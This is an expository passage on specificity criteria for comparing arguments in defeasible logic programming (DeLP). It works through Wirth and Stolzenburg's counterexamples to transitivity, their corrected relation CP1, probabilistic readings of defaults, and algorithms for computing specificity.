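García and Simari define defeaters and trees so that they work with any way of comparing arguments. In their outline of the program in Prolog, a logic programming language, a counterargument is a defeater unless a test named "better" ranks the attacked subargument above it. A programmer can change that test without changing the rest of the program. d-Prolog and similar systems usually build the comparison of rules into the derivation, which ties them to one criterion.

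García and Simari use the Acme shares to illustrate a priority criterion. One argument beats another if at least one of its defaults outranks a default in the other, and none of the other's defaults outranks one of its own. They also suggest using specificity first, and priorities only if neither argument is more specific. Specificity would settle everything about Diego in the soccer program. For Nixon, a programmer could add a priority between the Quaker and Republican defaults.

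Other work has changed the specificity test itself, partly to make it easier to run. Loui, Norman and colleagues (1992), in *Computing Specificity*, implemented Poole's rule and found they had to correct Simari and Loui's lemma about pruning the search, and therefore revise Poole's concept. Capobianco, Chesñevar and Simari reformulated specificity for a version of DeLP that works from observations, and proved their definition equivalent to the original. Dialectical trees have remained central to DeLP, which Soto, Deagustini and colleagues (2024) still describe as a procedure that uses them to compute whether statements are warranted.

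### Presumptions

A presumption is a default with no conditions, such as "Diego is eager, unless there is reason to think otherwise". It is weaker than a fact because other arguments can defeat it. García and Simari add presumptions to DeLP as an extension. This extension doesn't change the definitions of attack, defeat and warrant, but the specificity criterion can give bad results when arguments use presumptions.

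This is because a presumption belongs to the argument's defaults and so remains available during the test, whereas a fact does not. If the soccer program contains "Diego is eager" as a presumption instead of a fact, the eager argument includes that presumption, and "Diego is a libero" is enough to activate it. "Diego is a libero" also activates the libero argument, and every set that non-trivially activates either argument contains "libero". The two arguments therefore tie, although the eager argument still uses more information.

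DeLP's answer about Diego is still YES, but for a different reason. The libero argument now blocks the eager argument, so the eager argument cannot establish that he kicks. In the tree for the player argument, however, the eager argument blocks the libero argument, and no further argument may be used against it, so the player argument is reinstated. DeLP now concludes that Diego kicks because players generally do, even though he is known to be a libero and liberos generally do not.

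Stolzenburg and colleagues exclude presumptions. They note that two arguments that rest only on presumptions cannot be ranked, even if one uses all of the other's presumptions and more. García and Simari suggest always preferring arguments based on facts to those based on presumptions. This would help when each argument rests on only one kind of support, but the modified eager argument rests on both. It uses more information than the libero argument, but some of that information is less certain, and the rule does not determine which difference matters more.

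### Should a less specific argument come back?

Reinstatement also causes trouble beyond presumptions. Bodanza and Alessio (2017) argue in *Rethinking specificity in defeasible reasoning and its effect in argument reinstatement* that DeLP can justify conclusions fallaciously when it reinstates an argument that is not among the most specific available.

A small change to the soccer program produces such a case. Suppose players typically take more than two shots in a match, liberos typically take none, and eager liberos typically take at least one. Diego is again an eager libero. The libero argument defeats the player argument, and the eager argument defeats the libero argument. The eager argument does not conflict with the player argument, because someone who takes more than two shots also takes at least one. DeLP therefore reinstates the player argument and concludes that Diego takes more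 than two shots. But the most specific default about him supports only "at least one". The higher figure comes from a generalization about players that he was already known not to fit.

In the original soccer program, reinstatement did no harm because the eager argument reached the same conclusion as the player argument, but here the eager argument reaches a weaker conclusion.

Alessio (2016), in *Argumentos Máximamente Específicos en Argumentación Rebatible*, proposes filtering arguments before they enter the dispute. An argument passes only if no argument with more specific evidence supports the opposite conclusion or a more general one. The player argument about shots fails both tests because the libero argument supports the opposite and the eager argument supports the more general claim of at least one shot. Bodanza and Alessio instead keep DeLP's proper defeaters and add "cautious defeaters"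 to remove arguments that are not maximally specific. They trace the idea to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who required statistical explanations to take account of all the relevant information about a case.

Under Alessio's filter, the original program still supports the conclusion that Diego kicks, but only through the eager argument. If his eagerness is merely presumed, the filter removes the player argument, and the libero and eager arguments block each other, so the answer changes from YES to UNDECIDED.

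## Are these comparisons transitive, and do they survive conjunction?

Looking for the most specific arguments, as Alessio's filter does, makes sense only if the comparison puts arguments in a consistent order. In 1992, Simari and Loui stated as a lemma that their comparison does this. Other researchers seem to have taken this for granted until Wirth and Stolzenburg refuted it in 2013. A counterexample needs only three facts and five rules, and it works against P1, P2 and P3.

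### What P3 adds

P3 repairs the tie between the drink and beer arguments. Let T₀ be the set of literals that follow from the facts and strict rules alone. Then A = ⟨D1, g1⟩ is more specific than B = ⟨D2, g2⟩ under P3 if:

1. A is more specific than B under P2, and
2. if g2 is in T₀, then g1 is in T₀ too.

In that example, thirst leads to a drink by a strict rule but to a beer only by a default, so T₀ contains "drink" but not "beer". The beer argument fails the second condition, so it is no longer more specific than the drink argument. The drink argument still meets both conditions in the other direction, so it is the more specific of the two. In general, the second condition prevents an argument that needs defaults from counting as equally specific as one that doesn't.

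P2 is harder to satisfy than P1, and P3 is harder to satisfy than P2. An argument that is more specific than another under P3 is therefore also more specific under P1 and P2, and one that is not more specific under P1 is not more specific under P2 or P3. This lets Wirth and Stolzenburg refute the transitivity of all three relations with one example.

### The counterexample

The smallest version comes from Wirth and Stolzenburg, who use it to choose between beer, wine and vodka. In neutral letters, the facts are h, s and x, and the only strict rule is "m gives k". There are three arguments:

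- A1 concludes p, using the defaults "h, s and x give m" and "m gives p".
- A2 concludes k, using the default "s and x give k".
- A3 concludes t, using the default "x gives t".

| Test set | A1, for p | A2, for k | A3, for t |
|---|---|---|---|
| {h, s, x} | Activated | Activated | Activated |
| {s, x} | No | Activated | Activated |
| {x} | No | No | Activated |
| {m} | Activated | k follows without A2's default | No |

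The first three rows are as expected. A1 needs three facts, A2 needs two of them, and A3 needs one, so A1 should beat A2, A2 should beat A3, and A1 should beat A3. The last row does not fit this pattern.

A1 beats A2. The minimal sets that activate A1 non-trivially are {h, s, x} and {m}, and both also yield k, the first by A2's default and the second by the strict rule. The reverse fails because {s, x} activates A2 but not A1. A2 beats A3 because the only minimal set that activates A2 non-trivially, {s, x}, also activates A3, while {x} activates A3 but not A2.

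But A1 and A3 are incomparable. A1 does not beat A3, because {m} activates A1 but not A3, and A3 does not beat A1, because {x} activates only A3.

The problem arises from m, an intermediate claim of A1 that follows from the facts only with the help of a default. P1, P2 and P3 still allow m as a test fact, because they draw test sets from everything that the facts, strict rules and defaults together can produce. A1 fails the test on {m} when it is compared with A3. When A2 is compared with A3, the non-triviality condition excludes {m}, because m yields k without A2's default. A2 therefore beats A3 without having to pass the test on {m}.

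### Preferences that run in a circle

The same mechanism can cause a worse problem than a missing preference. Let f be the only fact, and let three arguments use only defaults: one from f to u to U, one from f to v to V, and one from f to w to W. Add three strict rules: u gives V, v gives W, and w gives U.

The set {f} activates all three arguments. The set {u} activates the argument for U and yields V by a strict rule, but it does not activate the argument for W. Similarly, {v} yields V and W but not U, and {w} yields W and U but not V. The argument for U is therefore strictly more specific than the argument for V, which is strictly more specific than the argument for W, which is strictly more specific than the argument for U. Each argument is less specific than one of the others, so none is the most specific.

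### Does this affect DeLP?

DeLP compares arguments only when they conflict, and nothing in either example makes the conclusions conflict. Wirth and Stolzenburg suggest adding strict rules that make the conclusions incompatible. This would not work in DeLP, because A1 derives m, and k follows strictly from m. If p and k were incompatible, A1 would contradict the strict rules, and DeLP would reject it. Wirth and Stolzenburg can suggest this because they accept self-contradictory arguments.

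A slightly larger program does cause the problem in DeLP. It keeps the facts, A2, A3 and the strict rule "m gives k", and makes p, k and t mutually exclusive. It replaces A1 with an argument whose only default is "h and s give r", and adds the strict rules "r and x give p" and "r and m give p". It also adds a separate default, "h gives m", so that m can still serve as a test fact.

The new A1 derives r and p but not m, so it is consistent. Its smallest non-trivial activation sets are {h, s, x} and {h, s, m}. Both yield k, so A1 still beats A2. A2 beats A3 as before. But {h, s, m} does not activate A3, so A1 and A3 are again incomparable. In DeLP's terms, A1 is a proper defeater of A2, and A2 of A3, but A1 and A3 only block each other.

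Wirth and Stolzenburg reject the rule that A1 beats A3 whenever a chain of preferences connects them, because they see no direct intuitive reason for the resulting relation and no efficient way to compute it. The rule would turn the circle of U, V and W into a three-way tie without explaining what went wrong. It would also not help with a different problem, which Poole noticed in 1985.

### Joining two winning arguments

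Suppose one argument is more specific than its rival, and a second argument, on another subject, is more specific than its own rival. The two arguments together should then be more specific than the two rivals together. Wirth and Stolzenburg call this property monotonicity of conjunction and consider it as indispensable as transitivity. They illustrate it with geometry. Squares are more specific than rectangles and circles are more specific than ellipses, so a square inscribed in a circle should be more specific than a rectangle inscribed in an ellipse.

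Poole gave an example in which his criterion lacks it. The original uses only letters, but one can read it as a story about Fred and Edna. The facts are that Fred is a student (a) and Edna is an emu (d). All the rules about them are defaults, including "emus are birds":

- Students are unemployed (a gives ¬c).
- Students are adults (a gives b), and adults are employed (b gives c).
- Emus do not fly (d gives ¬f).
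- Emus are birds (d gives e), and birds fly (e gives f).

Two strict rules combine the results. One lets us conclude g1, "Fred is unemployed and Edna does not fly", from ¬c and ¬f. The other lets us conclude g2, "Fred is employed and Edna flies", from c and f.

Taken separately, the arguments compare as expected. "Fred is a student" activates both the argument that he has a job and the argument that he is unemployed, but "Fred is an adult" activates only the argument that he has a job. The argument that he is unemployed is therefore strictly more specific. Similarly, the argument that Edna does not fly is strictly more specific than the argument that she does.

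The joined arguments, however, are incomparable. If Fred is a student and Edna does not fly, the test set is {a, ¬f}. This set activates the argument for g1, because the default about students supplies the other half of g1. It does not activate the argument for g2, because nothing shows that Edna flies. If Fred is a student and Edna flies, the test set is {a, f}, which activates the argument for g2 but not the one for g1.

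Again an intermediate claim serves as a test fact. When the arguments about Edna stand alone, ¬f (Edna does not fly) is a conclusion, so the non-triviality condition excludes it. In the joined argument, ¬f is only a step towards g1 and does not yield g1 by itself, so {a, ¬f} is a legitimate test set. Poole noted that requiring test facts to be compatible with the argument's own defaults would not help. The argument for g1 includes ¬f as a step, so ¬f is compatible with it.

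### CP1: testing only with what is known

Wirth and Stolzenburg propose a corrected relation, CP1, with two main changes. First, test sets may contain only literals from T₀, so an intermediate claim that depends on a default can no longer serve as a test fact. Second, an argument may use the facts of the case again after its defaults have been applied.

In the new sense, a set H activates ⟨D, g⟩ if H, the defaults in D and the strict rules yield statements from which g follows by the strict rules and the facts of the case. A = ⟨D1, g1⟩ is then more specific than B = ⟨D2, g2⟩ under CP1 if either:

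1. g1 is in T₀, or
2. g2 is not in T₀, and every set H of literals from T₀ that activates A also activates B.

Under the first clause, the drink argument beats the beer argument. CP1 omits the non-triviality condition because it would be redundant. If a test set from T₀ yielded g1 by strict rules alone, g1 would be in T₀, and the first clause would already apply.

The second change concerns facts that an argument needs only at the end. Suppose that students typically have no income and typically do not qualify for aid, but that, by a strict rule, anyone over 18 without an income qualifies. Maria is a student and is over 18. Under P2, the argument that she qualifies is strictly more specific, because it needs both "student" and "over 18", whereas the opposing argument needs only "student". But her age has no bearing on whether students have an income, and it is used only when the strict rule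 is applied. Under CP1, "student" is enough to activate both arguments, so they tie.

### Why CP1 is transitive

Suppose that, under CP1, A is more specific than B and B is more specific than C. If A's conclusion is in T₀, A is more specific than C by the first clause. If it isn't, A is more specific than B by the second clause, so B's conclusion isn't in T₀ either. B is then more specific than C by the second clause too, so C's conclusion isn't in T₀ and every test set that activates B activates C. Every test set that activates A activates B, and therefore C, so A is more specific than C by the second clause.

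The proof works because all the comparisons use the same test sets. Under P2, a set that activates A non-trivially might activate B only trivially, and then the second comparison does not cover that set.

Transitivity also rules out cycles of strict preferences. If T₀ is finite, any collection of arguments contains at least one to which no other argument in the collection is strictly preferred.

| Arguments compared | P3 | CP1 |
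|---|---|---|
| A1 and A3 in the first counterexample | Incomparable | A1 wins |
| The arguments for U, V and W | Each beats the next, in a circle | All three tie |
| The joined arguments about Fred and Edna | Incomparable | Tie |
| The same, with "emus are birds" as a strict rule | Incomparable | The argument for g1 wins |

In the first counterexample, T₀ contains only h, s and x, so {m} is no longer available. Only the first three rows of the earlier table remain, and A1 beats both A2 and A3. In the circle, the only test sets left are {f} and the empty set, and {f} activates all three arguments.

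The result for Fred and Edna is less of a victory. T₀ contains only "Fred is a student" and "Edna is an emu", and each joined argument needs both. But the separate arguments now tie as well, since "Fred is an adult" and "Edna is a bird" depend on defaults and cannot be test facts. CP1 thus restores agreement between the parts and the whole by giving up the preferences that P3 had for the parts. (Whether an argument should lose for taking an extra defeasible step is a separate question.)

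CP1 does better when "emus are birds" is a strict rule. "Edna is a bird" is then in T₀, and it and "Fred is a student" together activate only the argument for g2. CP1 therefore prefers the argument that Edna does not fly, finds a tie between the arguments about Fred's job, and prefers the joined argument for g1. P3 still cannot rank the joined arguments, because {a, ¬f} and {a, f} remain test sets.

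### CP1 can also fail under conjunction

Wirth and Stolzenburg call monotonicity of conjunction obvious for CP1 when all the arguments need defaults. It does not always hold, because joining two arguments pools their defaults, and one argument's defaults may help the other.

Suppose today is a holiday and it is snowing. By default, an office is empty on holidays, and also empty when it snows. In an empty office, the lights are off and the phone goes unanswered. Two other defaults conflict with these conclusions. On holidays the lights are on, because the cleaners come, and when it snows somebody answers the phone, because there is an emergency line.

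Joined arguments should tie when their parts do, but they can fail to. Suppose the argument that the lights are off because it is a holiday and the office is empty ties with the argument that they are on, since "holiday" activates both. Suppose also that the argument that the phone goes unanswered because it is snowing and the office is empty ties with the argument that somebody answers, since "snow" activates both. When the arguments are joined, "holiday" alone is enough to show that the office is empty, and the pooled defaults then give both "lights off" and "phone unanswered". The opposing pair still needs both "holiday" and "snow", so it is strictly more specific.

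The property holds if neither argument's defaults help to derive the other's conclusion, as with Fred and Edna. In that case, a test set that activates the joined argument also activates each part separately, and so activates both rivals.

Wirth and Stolzenburg acknowledge an exception when one part needs no defaults. Such a part wins automatically under the first clause of CP1. Once it is joined to a part that needs defaults, the combined conclusion is no longer in T₀, and the comparison depends on activation sets. They accept this exception so that conclusions that are certain are always preferred.

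### When CP1 keeps P3's preferences

Wirth and Stolzenburg prove that if A is at least as specific as B under P3, it is also at least as specific under CP1, provided that every strict rule has at most one condition. Strict rules with several conditions are also allowed if none of those conditions is in T₀. A strict preference under P3 may then become a tie under CP1, as it did for Fred's job, but it cannot be reversed.

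The proviso ensures that reusing the facts after the defaults adds nothing new, so the old and new senses of activation are the same for an argument that needs defaults. CP1's test sets are all nontrivial and all among P3's, so an argument that passes P3's test also passes CP1's.

The larger program for DeLP shows why the proviso matters. Its strict rule "r and x give p" has two conditions, and x is a fact. Under CP1, {h, s} activates A1, because x can be added after the default has produced r. But {h, s} does not activate A2, so A1 no longer beats A2, although it did under P3. CP1 avoids the break in transitivity here by dropping the first preference in the chain rather than adding the missing one.

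In other cases CP1 ranks arguments that P3 cannot. Wirth and Stolzenburg take an example from earlier work by Stolzenburg and colleagues, with the facts c, d and e. By default, d gives a, e gives b, and e gives f. One argument derives a and b, then applies the default "a and b give ¬x". Another also derives a and b, but applies "a, b and c give x". The second argument uses everything the first uses, plus c, so it ought to win, and it does under CP1.

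Under P3 the two are incomparable because of the strict rule "a and f give x". With this rule, the test set {d, f} activates the argument for x without b or c, but does not activate the argument for ¬x. The claim f comes from a default that neither argument uses. Wirth and Stolzenburg conclude that P3 almost always fails to prefer any argument once examples grow a little. Their small, hand-made examples show that P3 fails easily, but they don't measure how often it would fail in a real knowledge base.

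### When "more precise" and "more concise" pull apart

Neither P3 nor CP1 can rank two arguments if one is more concise and the other more precise. A simpler example than Wirth and Stolzenburg's abstract case is enough to show the conflict. Edna is a frightened emu. Under a strict rule, emus are birds. The two defaults are that emus do not fly and that frightened birds fly.

The argument that Edna does not fly is more concise, because it starts from "emu" rather than the wider class "bird". The argument that she flies is more precise, because it also uses the fact that she is frightened. "Edna is an emu" activates only the first argument, and "Edna is a frightened bird" activates only the second. Everything in these test sets is in T₀, so the two arguments are incomparable under CP1, just as they are under P1, P2 and P3.

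This seems right. The rules cover how being an emu affects flying and how fright affects birds in general, but not how fright affects emus. A default about frightened emus would settle the matter, whichever conclusion it supported, because an argument from "frightened emu" is strictly more specific than both of the others.

### What became of the repair

In discussions with other researchers, Wirth and Stolzenburg found that the main obstacle to accepting CP1 was the tie it produces in cases like Fred's job. Some had grown so used to P3's preference in such cases that they considered it essential. Their objection concerns only that preference and does not affect the proof that P1, P2 and P3 are not transitive.

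The best-documented use of the corrected ordering is by the same researchers, in *The RatioLog Project*, which applied it to question answering. The LogAnswer system often finds several candidate answers, each with its own derivation, and the researchers wanted to prefer answers with more specific derivations. According to the project report, the corrected ordering can compare more arguments in practice than Poole's relation.

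Uptake elsewhere appears to have been small. The MaRDI portal, an index of mathematical research, lists only three works that cite the journal paper by Wirth and Stolzenburg. Technical obstacles alone do not explain this, since DeLP's comparison criterion can be replaced. But computing CP1 still takes a lot of work, and Wirth and Stolzenburg introduced a variant, CP2, partly to make it easier.

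## Does an extra intermediate claim make an argument less specific?

CP1's most disputed result is a tie between two arguments about Fred's job. Both start from the single fact that he is a student. The first reaches its conclusion directly, while the second first derives that he is an adult. P1, P2 and P3 all treat the second argument as less specific.

### The student example

In Poole's version of the example, the only fact is that Fred is a student, and there are no strict rules. The direct argument uses the default "students are unemployed", and the chain argument uses the defaults "students are adults" and "adults are employed".

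| Supposed about Fred | Direct argument | Chain argument | Available as a test under |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is a student | Activated | Activated | P1, P2, P3 and CP1 |
| He is an adult | No | Activated | P1, P2 and P3 only |

Because "adult" activates only the chain argument, the direct argument is strictly more specific under P2.

P1 gives the same answer. The direct argument's default yields nothing about Fred's job from the test fact "Fred is an adult", so P1's third condition does not exclude that fact. P3 also gives the same answer, because neither conclusion follows without defaults.

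Under CP1, "student" is the only test fact, and it activates both arguments, so they tie.

### When students are adults by a strict rule

If the university admits only adults, "students are adults" is a strict rule. CP1 can then use "adult" as a test fact, just as it could use "bird" once "emus are birds" was strict, and the direct argument wins under CP1 too.

The change matters because students are a subclass of adults only if every student is an adult. In that case, a rule about students covers a narrower group than a rule about adults. If students are only typically adults, the two classes may merely overlap, and then neither is narrower than the other. CP1 thus follows the everyday meaning of "more specific".

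Other small changes also affect the result:

| Change to the example | P3 | CP1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Direct argument wins | Tie |
| "Students are adults" becomes strict | Direct argument wins | Direct argument wins |
| "Adults are employed" becomes strict | Tie | Tie |
| "Fred is an adult" becomes a fact, and the chain argument keeps both defaults | Direct argument wins | Direct argument wins |
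| "Fred is an adult" becomes a fact, and the chain argument drops the default it no longer needs | Incomparable | Incomparable |

In the third row, "students are adults" leads strictly to "employed". Two defaults then have the same condition but incompatible consequences, and neither is more specific than the other.

The last row applies to DeLP, which does not allow arguments to contain unnecessary defaults. Once Fred's adulthood is a fact, the argument that he is employed needs only the default "adults are employed". "Student" then activates only the direct argument, and "adult" activates only the opposing one. Learning that Fred is an adult, which the rules already led one to expect, thus changes the direct argument from a proper defeater into a blocking one.

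Wirth and Stolzenburg allow arguments to keep unnecessary defaults, so they get the result in the fourth row. They call the original example unstable because the preference changes with small alterations that a reader may overlook, and they warn against relying on intuitions about it.

### Overall effect or fine structure?

Under Wirth and Stolzenburg's convention for strict rules, a programmer who writes "liberos are players" without the reverse means that some players are not liberos. They argue that this reasoning does not extend to defaults. Someone who writes "students are typically adults" does not mean that all students are adults, and usually cannot describe exactly which students the default covers. The rule language also cannot express that two classes typically coincide, so a reader can infer nothing from the absence of a reverse rule.

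Wirth and Stolzenburg also ask whether inserting an intermediate claim should make a default less specific. If the rules contained the single default "students are employed", it would tie with "students are unemployed" under every version of the criterion. If we replace it with "students are adults" and "adults are employed", the same fact still leads to the same conclusion, but the argument now loses under P3. Wirth and Stolzenburg think it should not lose, because a criterion based on logical consequence should depend on the "global semantic effect" of defaults, meaning which facts lead to which conclusions, and not on how many steps the derivation takes.

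They support this with a variation on Poole's example of joined arguments, which one can read as a story about a loan. Fred is a student and has a bank account. The first two strict rules below are the bank's policy:

- Strict rule: unemployed people do not get loans.
- Strict rule: employed people with good credit get loans.
- Defaults: the three about students and adults, plus "people with bank accounts pay their bills on time" and "people who pay on time have good credit".

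The argument against the loan needs only "student", while the argument for it needs both "student" and "has an account". Under CP1, the argument for the loan is strictly more specific. Under P3, the two are incomparable, because "adult" and "has an account" activate only the argument for the loan, and "student" activates only the argument against it. Wirth and Stolzenburg count this in CP1's favour, since the argument for the loan uses more information. But the extra information concerns Fred's credit, while the conflict is over whether he has a job.

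An extra condition can also make no difference, as with the default about emus that are birds. Likewise, if "students are adults" is a strict rule and "students who are adults are employed" replaces "adults are employed", the arguments about Fred's job tie under P3 and CP1. Wirth and Stolzenburg conclude from a program of this form that judging a default's specificity requires considering the strict rules around it.

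If "students are adults" then becomes a default again, the arguments still tie, even under P3. The argument that Fred is employed now takes an extra defeasible step, but "adult" alone no longer activates it. Length alone therefore does not count against an argument under P3. An intermediate claim does count against an argument when that claim, without the fact that led to it, is enough to activate the argument but not its rival.

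### A census of students and adults

Probability gives a reason to prefer the direct argument. According to *Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds* (2013), a natural reason to assume that a particular bird flies is that most birds do. If defaults are such statistics, one can check them against a census. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 900 of them employed. It has 100 students, 90 of them adults. Only 5 students are employed, all of them adults.

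| Group | Number | Employed | Percent unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1,000 | 900 | 10 |
| Students | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Students who are adults | 90 | 5 | 94.4 |
| Adults who are not students | 910 | 895 | 1.6 |

All three defaults hold in at least 90 percent of cases, but 95 percent of students are unemployed. For someone who knows only that Fred is a student, the direct default is the better guide because it gives the relevant figure for students, while the chain combines a figure for students with one for adults in general. The town has 100 unemployed adults, so all 90 adult students could be among them. Both defaults in the chain could hold at 90 percent even if no student had a job.

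Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2015), in *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities*, calculate what a chain does guarantee. Let x be the proportion of adults who are employed, y the proportion of students who are adults, and t the proportion of students among all people who are students or adults. The proportion of students who are employed is then at least

xy − (1 − t)(1 − x)/t,

or zero if this is negative. In the census, x and y are both 0.9 and t is 100/1,010, which gives 0.81 − 0.91. The chain therefore guarantees nothing.

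If students were a larger group, the defaults "students are adults" and "adults are employed", each holding at 90 percent, would guarantee that a larger share of students have jobs. With 1,000 adults and 500 students, 450 of them adults, at most 100 adult students could be unemployed. At least 350 of the 500 students, or 70 percent, would then have jobs, so "students are unemployed" could not also hold at 90 percent. For all three defaults to hold at that level, at least eight ninths of adult students must be unemployed. Since at most a tenth of all adults can be unemployed, adult students can make up at most 11.25 percent of adults. The employment rate for adults therefore mostly describes people who are not students.

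Chaining does work under an extra assumption. *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults* (Neufeld and Poole, 2013) uses a weaker reading, in which a default means that its condition makes its conclusion more likely. The defaults from student to adult and from adult to having a job can then be chained if, once we know whether someone is an adult, learning that they are a student does not change the probability that they have a job. In the census, it changes that probability a great deal.

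Even if adult students were employed at the same rate as other adults, each step would weaken the support. The chain would establish only that 81 percent of students are employed adults, whereas a single default could give 90 percent. Splitting one default into two may therefore leave the argument's specificity unchanged under CP1 but make it weaker evidence.

A chain of defaults can be doubtful even when no other default opposes it. *Non-monotonic Negation in Probabilistic Deductive Databases* (2013) discusses a related example from Reiter and Criscuolo, in which high school dropouts are typically adults and adults are typically employed. Chaining these defaults leads to the undesirable conclusion that a particular dropout is employed, although no default about dropouts contradicts it.

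### Does the census refute CP1?

CP1 ranks the two arguments as equally specific, which does not mean they are equally likely to be right. CP1 is correct that students are not a subclass of adults, since ten of the students in the census are not adults. *Towards solving the multiple extension problem* (Neufeld and Poole, 2013) distinguishes comparing explanations by information implicit in the rules, as specificity does, from comparing them by a measurable property such as likelihood. Wirth and Stolzenburg similarly accept that there are valid reasons to prefer the direct argument, such as its shorter derivation, but consider them generally unrelated to specificity.

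However, the census also gives a reason that does concern specificity. If students are typically adults and typically unemployed, then students who are adults are typically unemployed too. This inference is called cautious monotonicity. If u is the proportion of students who are unemployed and y the proportion who are adults, Gilio and colleagues show that the proportion of adult students who are unemployed is at least (u + y − 1)/y. Here that lower bound is 0.85/0.9, or 94.4 percent, which is exactly the figure in the census.

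Adult students are a subclass of adults, whether or not all students are adults, so the defaults support a rule about a narrower class that contradicts "adults are employed". CP1 cannot take this into account. Even with the added rule "adult students are unemployed", "student" would remain the only test fact, and the arguments would still tie.

The objection is stronger in the loan example, where CP1 has a strict preference. If having a bank account makes no difference to whether students have jobs, at least 95 percent of students like Fred would be refused a loan, yet CP1 prefers the argument that he gets one. Here P3's failure to rank the arguments does less harm. (In DeLP, CP1's preference would not be enough to establish that Fred gets the loan, because the argument that he is unemployed would block one of the steps.)

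All of this depends on reading defaults as statistics. Neufeld and Poole report that Poole rejected that reading. For him, a default is a statement that someone is prepared to use in an explanation, and it need not mean "most" or "typically", so the census is not evidence for or against any of the three defaults. But someone who uses defaults to predict whether Fred has a job needs them to be reliable, and for that purpose treating the arguments as tied discards useful information. Geffner and Pearl's conditional entailment also favours the direct argument.

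The census does not repair P3, which is still not transitive. It also does not show that shorter arguments are better in general. The direct argument is better here because its default is about students, and all we know about Fred is that he is a student. When two arguments each pass through a different intermediate claim, neither has this advantage.

To restore the traditional preference while keeping CP1, Wirth and Stolzenburg suggest adding a second criterion that applies only to ties, such as the one between the arguments about Fred. For each way of deriving an argument's conclusion, they count the defaults on the longest path, and the smallest of these counts is the argument's score. The direct argument scores one and the chain argument scores two, so the direct argument is preferred. The combined ranking is still transitive.

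But this tie-breaker can conflict with the other property they consider indispensable, that joining winning arguments should produce a winning argument. Suppose Edna is an emu, and emus are birds by a strict rule. By default, emus are heavy, heavy animals do not fly, and birds fly. CP1 prefers the argument that Edna does not fly, although it uses two defaults, because "bird" activates only the argument that she flies. Suppose "emus run" and "emus do not run" are also defaults, which tie at one step each.

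Joining the arguments gives one that concludes "Edna does not fly, and she runs" and another that concludes "Edna flies, and she does not run". "Emu" is both necessary and sufficient to activate each, so the two tie under CP1. The tie-breaker then favors the second because its longest path has one default, while the first's has two. The preferred argument now concludes that Edna flies, although CP1 preferred the argument that she does not when flying was the only question.

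## What does it take to compute which argument is more specific?

One can list the test sets for Edna or Fred by hand. A program that followed the definition of P2 exactly would first have to find out which statements are derivable and then try every set of them, and n statements form 2ⁿ sets. The soccer program yields nine statements, five about Diego and four about Oli, so there are 512 test sets, although nothing about Oli affects the arguments about Diego. Thirty statements would form more than a billion sets.

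Stolzenburg and colleagues found two shortcuts. One generates only the test sets that matter to an argument, and the other compares derivations without test sets.

### Working backwards from the conclusion

The first shortcut starts from a derivation of the argument's conclusion. The strict rules and defaults in this derivation, without the facts, make up a completed argument. An algorithm then works backwards:

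1. Start with the set that contains only the conclusion, and label it trivial.
2. Pick a statement in the set that is the conclusion of a rule in the completed argument, and replace it with that rule's conditions to get a new set.
3. Label the new set non-trivial if the rule is a default or if the old set was already non-trivial. Otherwise label it trivial.
4. Continue until no new sets appear, and keep the non-trivial ones.

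For the player argument, the first set is {Diego kicks}. The default about players replaces it with {Diego is a player}, which is non-trivial. The strict rule about liberos then replaces that with {Diego is a libero}, and the expansion ends. The libero argument has only one non-trivial set, {Diego is a libero}. Testing {Diego is a player} and {Diego is a libero} is enough to confirm that the libero argument is strictly more specific.

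The saving is not always so large. Suppose an argument's last default has ten conditions, and a separate default derives each condition from its own fact. For each condition, a test set can contain either the condition or its fact, so the argument has 1,024 non-trivial activation sets. That is far fewer than the two million subsets of the 21 statements involved, but the number still doubles with every added condition.

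An argument can also have several completed versions, because different strict rules may supply the same step. The comparison then has to collect the sets from all these versions. Stolzenburg and colleagues prove that the result agrees with P2's strict preference if the algorithm starts from the right derivations.

### A default that neither argument uses

One might expect the right derivations to be those that use only the argument's own defaults. The example with which Wirth and Stolzenburg criticised P3, in which one argument uses everything its rival uses plus the fact c, shows that these are not enough. It can serve as a story about a football match. It rained overnight, it is January, and several players are ill. The rules are:

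- Defaults about the conditions: after overnight rain the pitch is wet, in January the fixture list is full, and in January it is freezing.
- Defaults about the match: if the pitch is wet and the fixture list is full, the match goes ahead. If several players are also ill, the match is off.
- Strict rule: if the pitch is wet and it is freezing, the match is off.

One argument concludes that the match is off because of the wet pitch, the full fixture list and the illness. The other leaves out the illness and concludes that the match goes ahead. Neither uses the default that it is freezing in January, but that default makes "it is freezing" derivable, so P2 allows that statement in a test set.

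Suppose only that it rained and that it is freezing. We can conclude from the first argument's defaults that the pitch is wet, and then from the strict rule that the match is cancelled. The second argument also lets us conclude that the pitch is wet, but not that the fixture list is full without the fact that it is January. This test set therefore activates only the first argument, while "the pitch is wet and the fixture list is full" activates only the second, so the two arguments are incomparable. Deleting the default about freezing would make the first argument strictly more specific, even though neither argument would change.

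To find the missing test set, the algorithm needs a third derivation, in which rain makes the pitch wet, January makes it freezing, and the strict rule cancels the match. Since the default about freezing is not part of the first argument, the algorithm cuts off everything below "it is freezing" in this derivation, a step Stolzenburg and colleagues call pruning. The pruned derivation starts from "it rained" and "it is freezing", the two members of that set. The proof that the first shortcut agrees with P2 requires all such pruned derivations.

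Pruning takes a lot of computation because the algorithm has to search for derivations that use defaults from anywhere in the program. The DeLP implementation therefore uses a definition that takes less computation and considers only derivations without outside defaults. In the football example, this definition misses the set with rain and freezing, so the argument that the match is off becomes strictly more specific. DeLP then answers YES when asked whether the match is off, but under the official definition the two arguments block each other and it should answer UNDECIDED.

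The definition that takes less computation arguably gives the better answer, since it uses the extra information about the players and agrees with CP1. It also avoids the failure of transitivity in the larger DeLP program described earlier, where the claim m that caused the failure came from a default outside A1. The comparison is still not transitive in general, because in the original counterexample m comes from one of A1's own defaults, so {m} remains a test set.

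### Comparing paths

The second shortcut treats a derivation as a tree, with the conclusion at the root and the facts at the leaves. A path is the set of nodes from a leaf up to, but not including, the root. The player argument has one path, {libero, player}. The libero argument also has one, {libero}, and the eager argument has two, {libero} and {eager}.

A test set activates an argument through a particular derivation if it contains at least one statement from every path. If each path in B's derivation contains all the statements of some path in A's derivation, then any test set with a statement from every path of A also has one from every path of B, so whatever activates A activates B. In the soccer program, the player argument's path {libero, player} contains the libero argument's path {libero}, but not the reverse, so the libero argument is strictly more specific.

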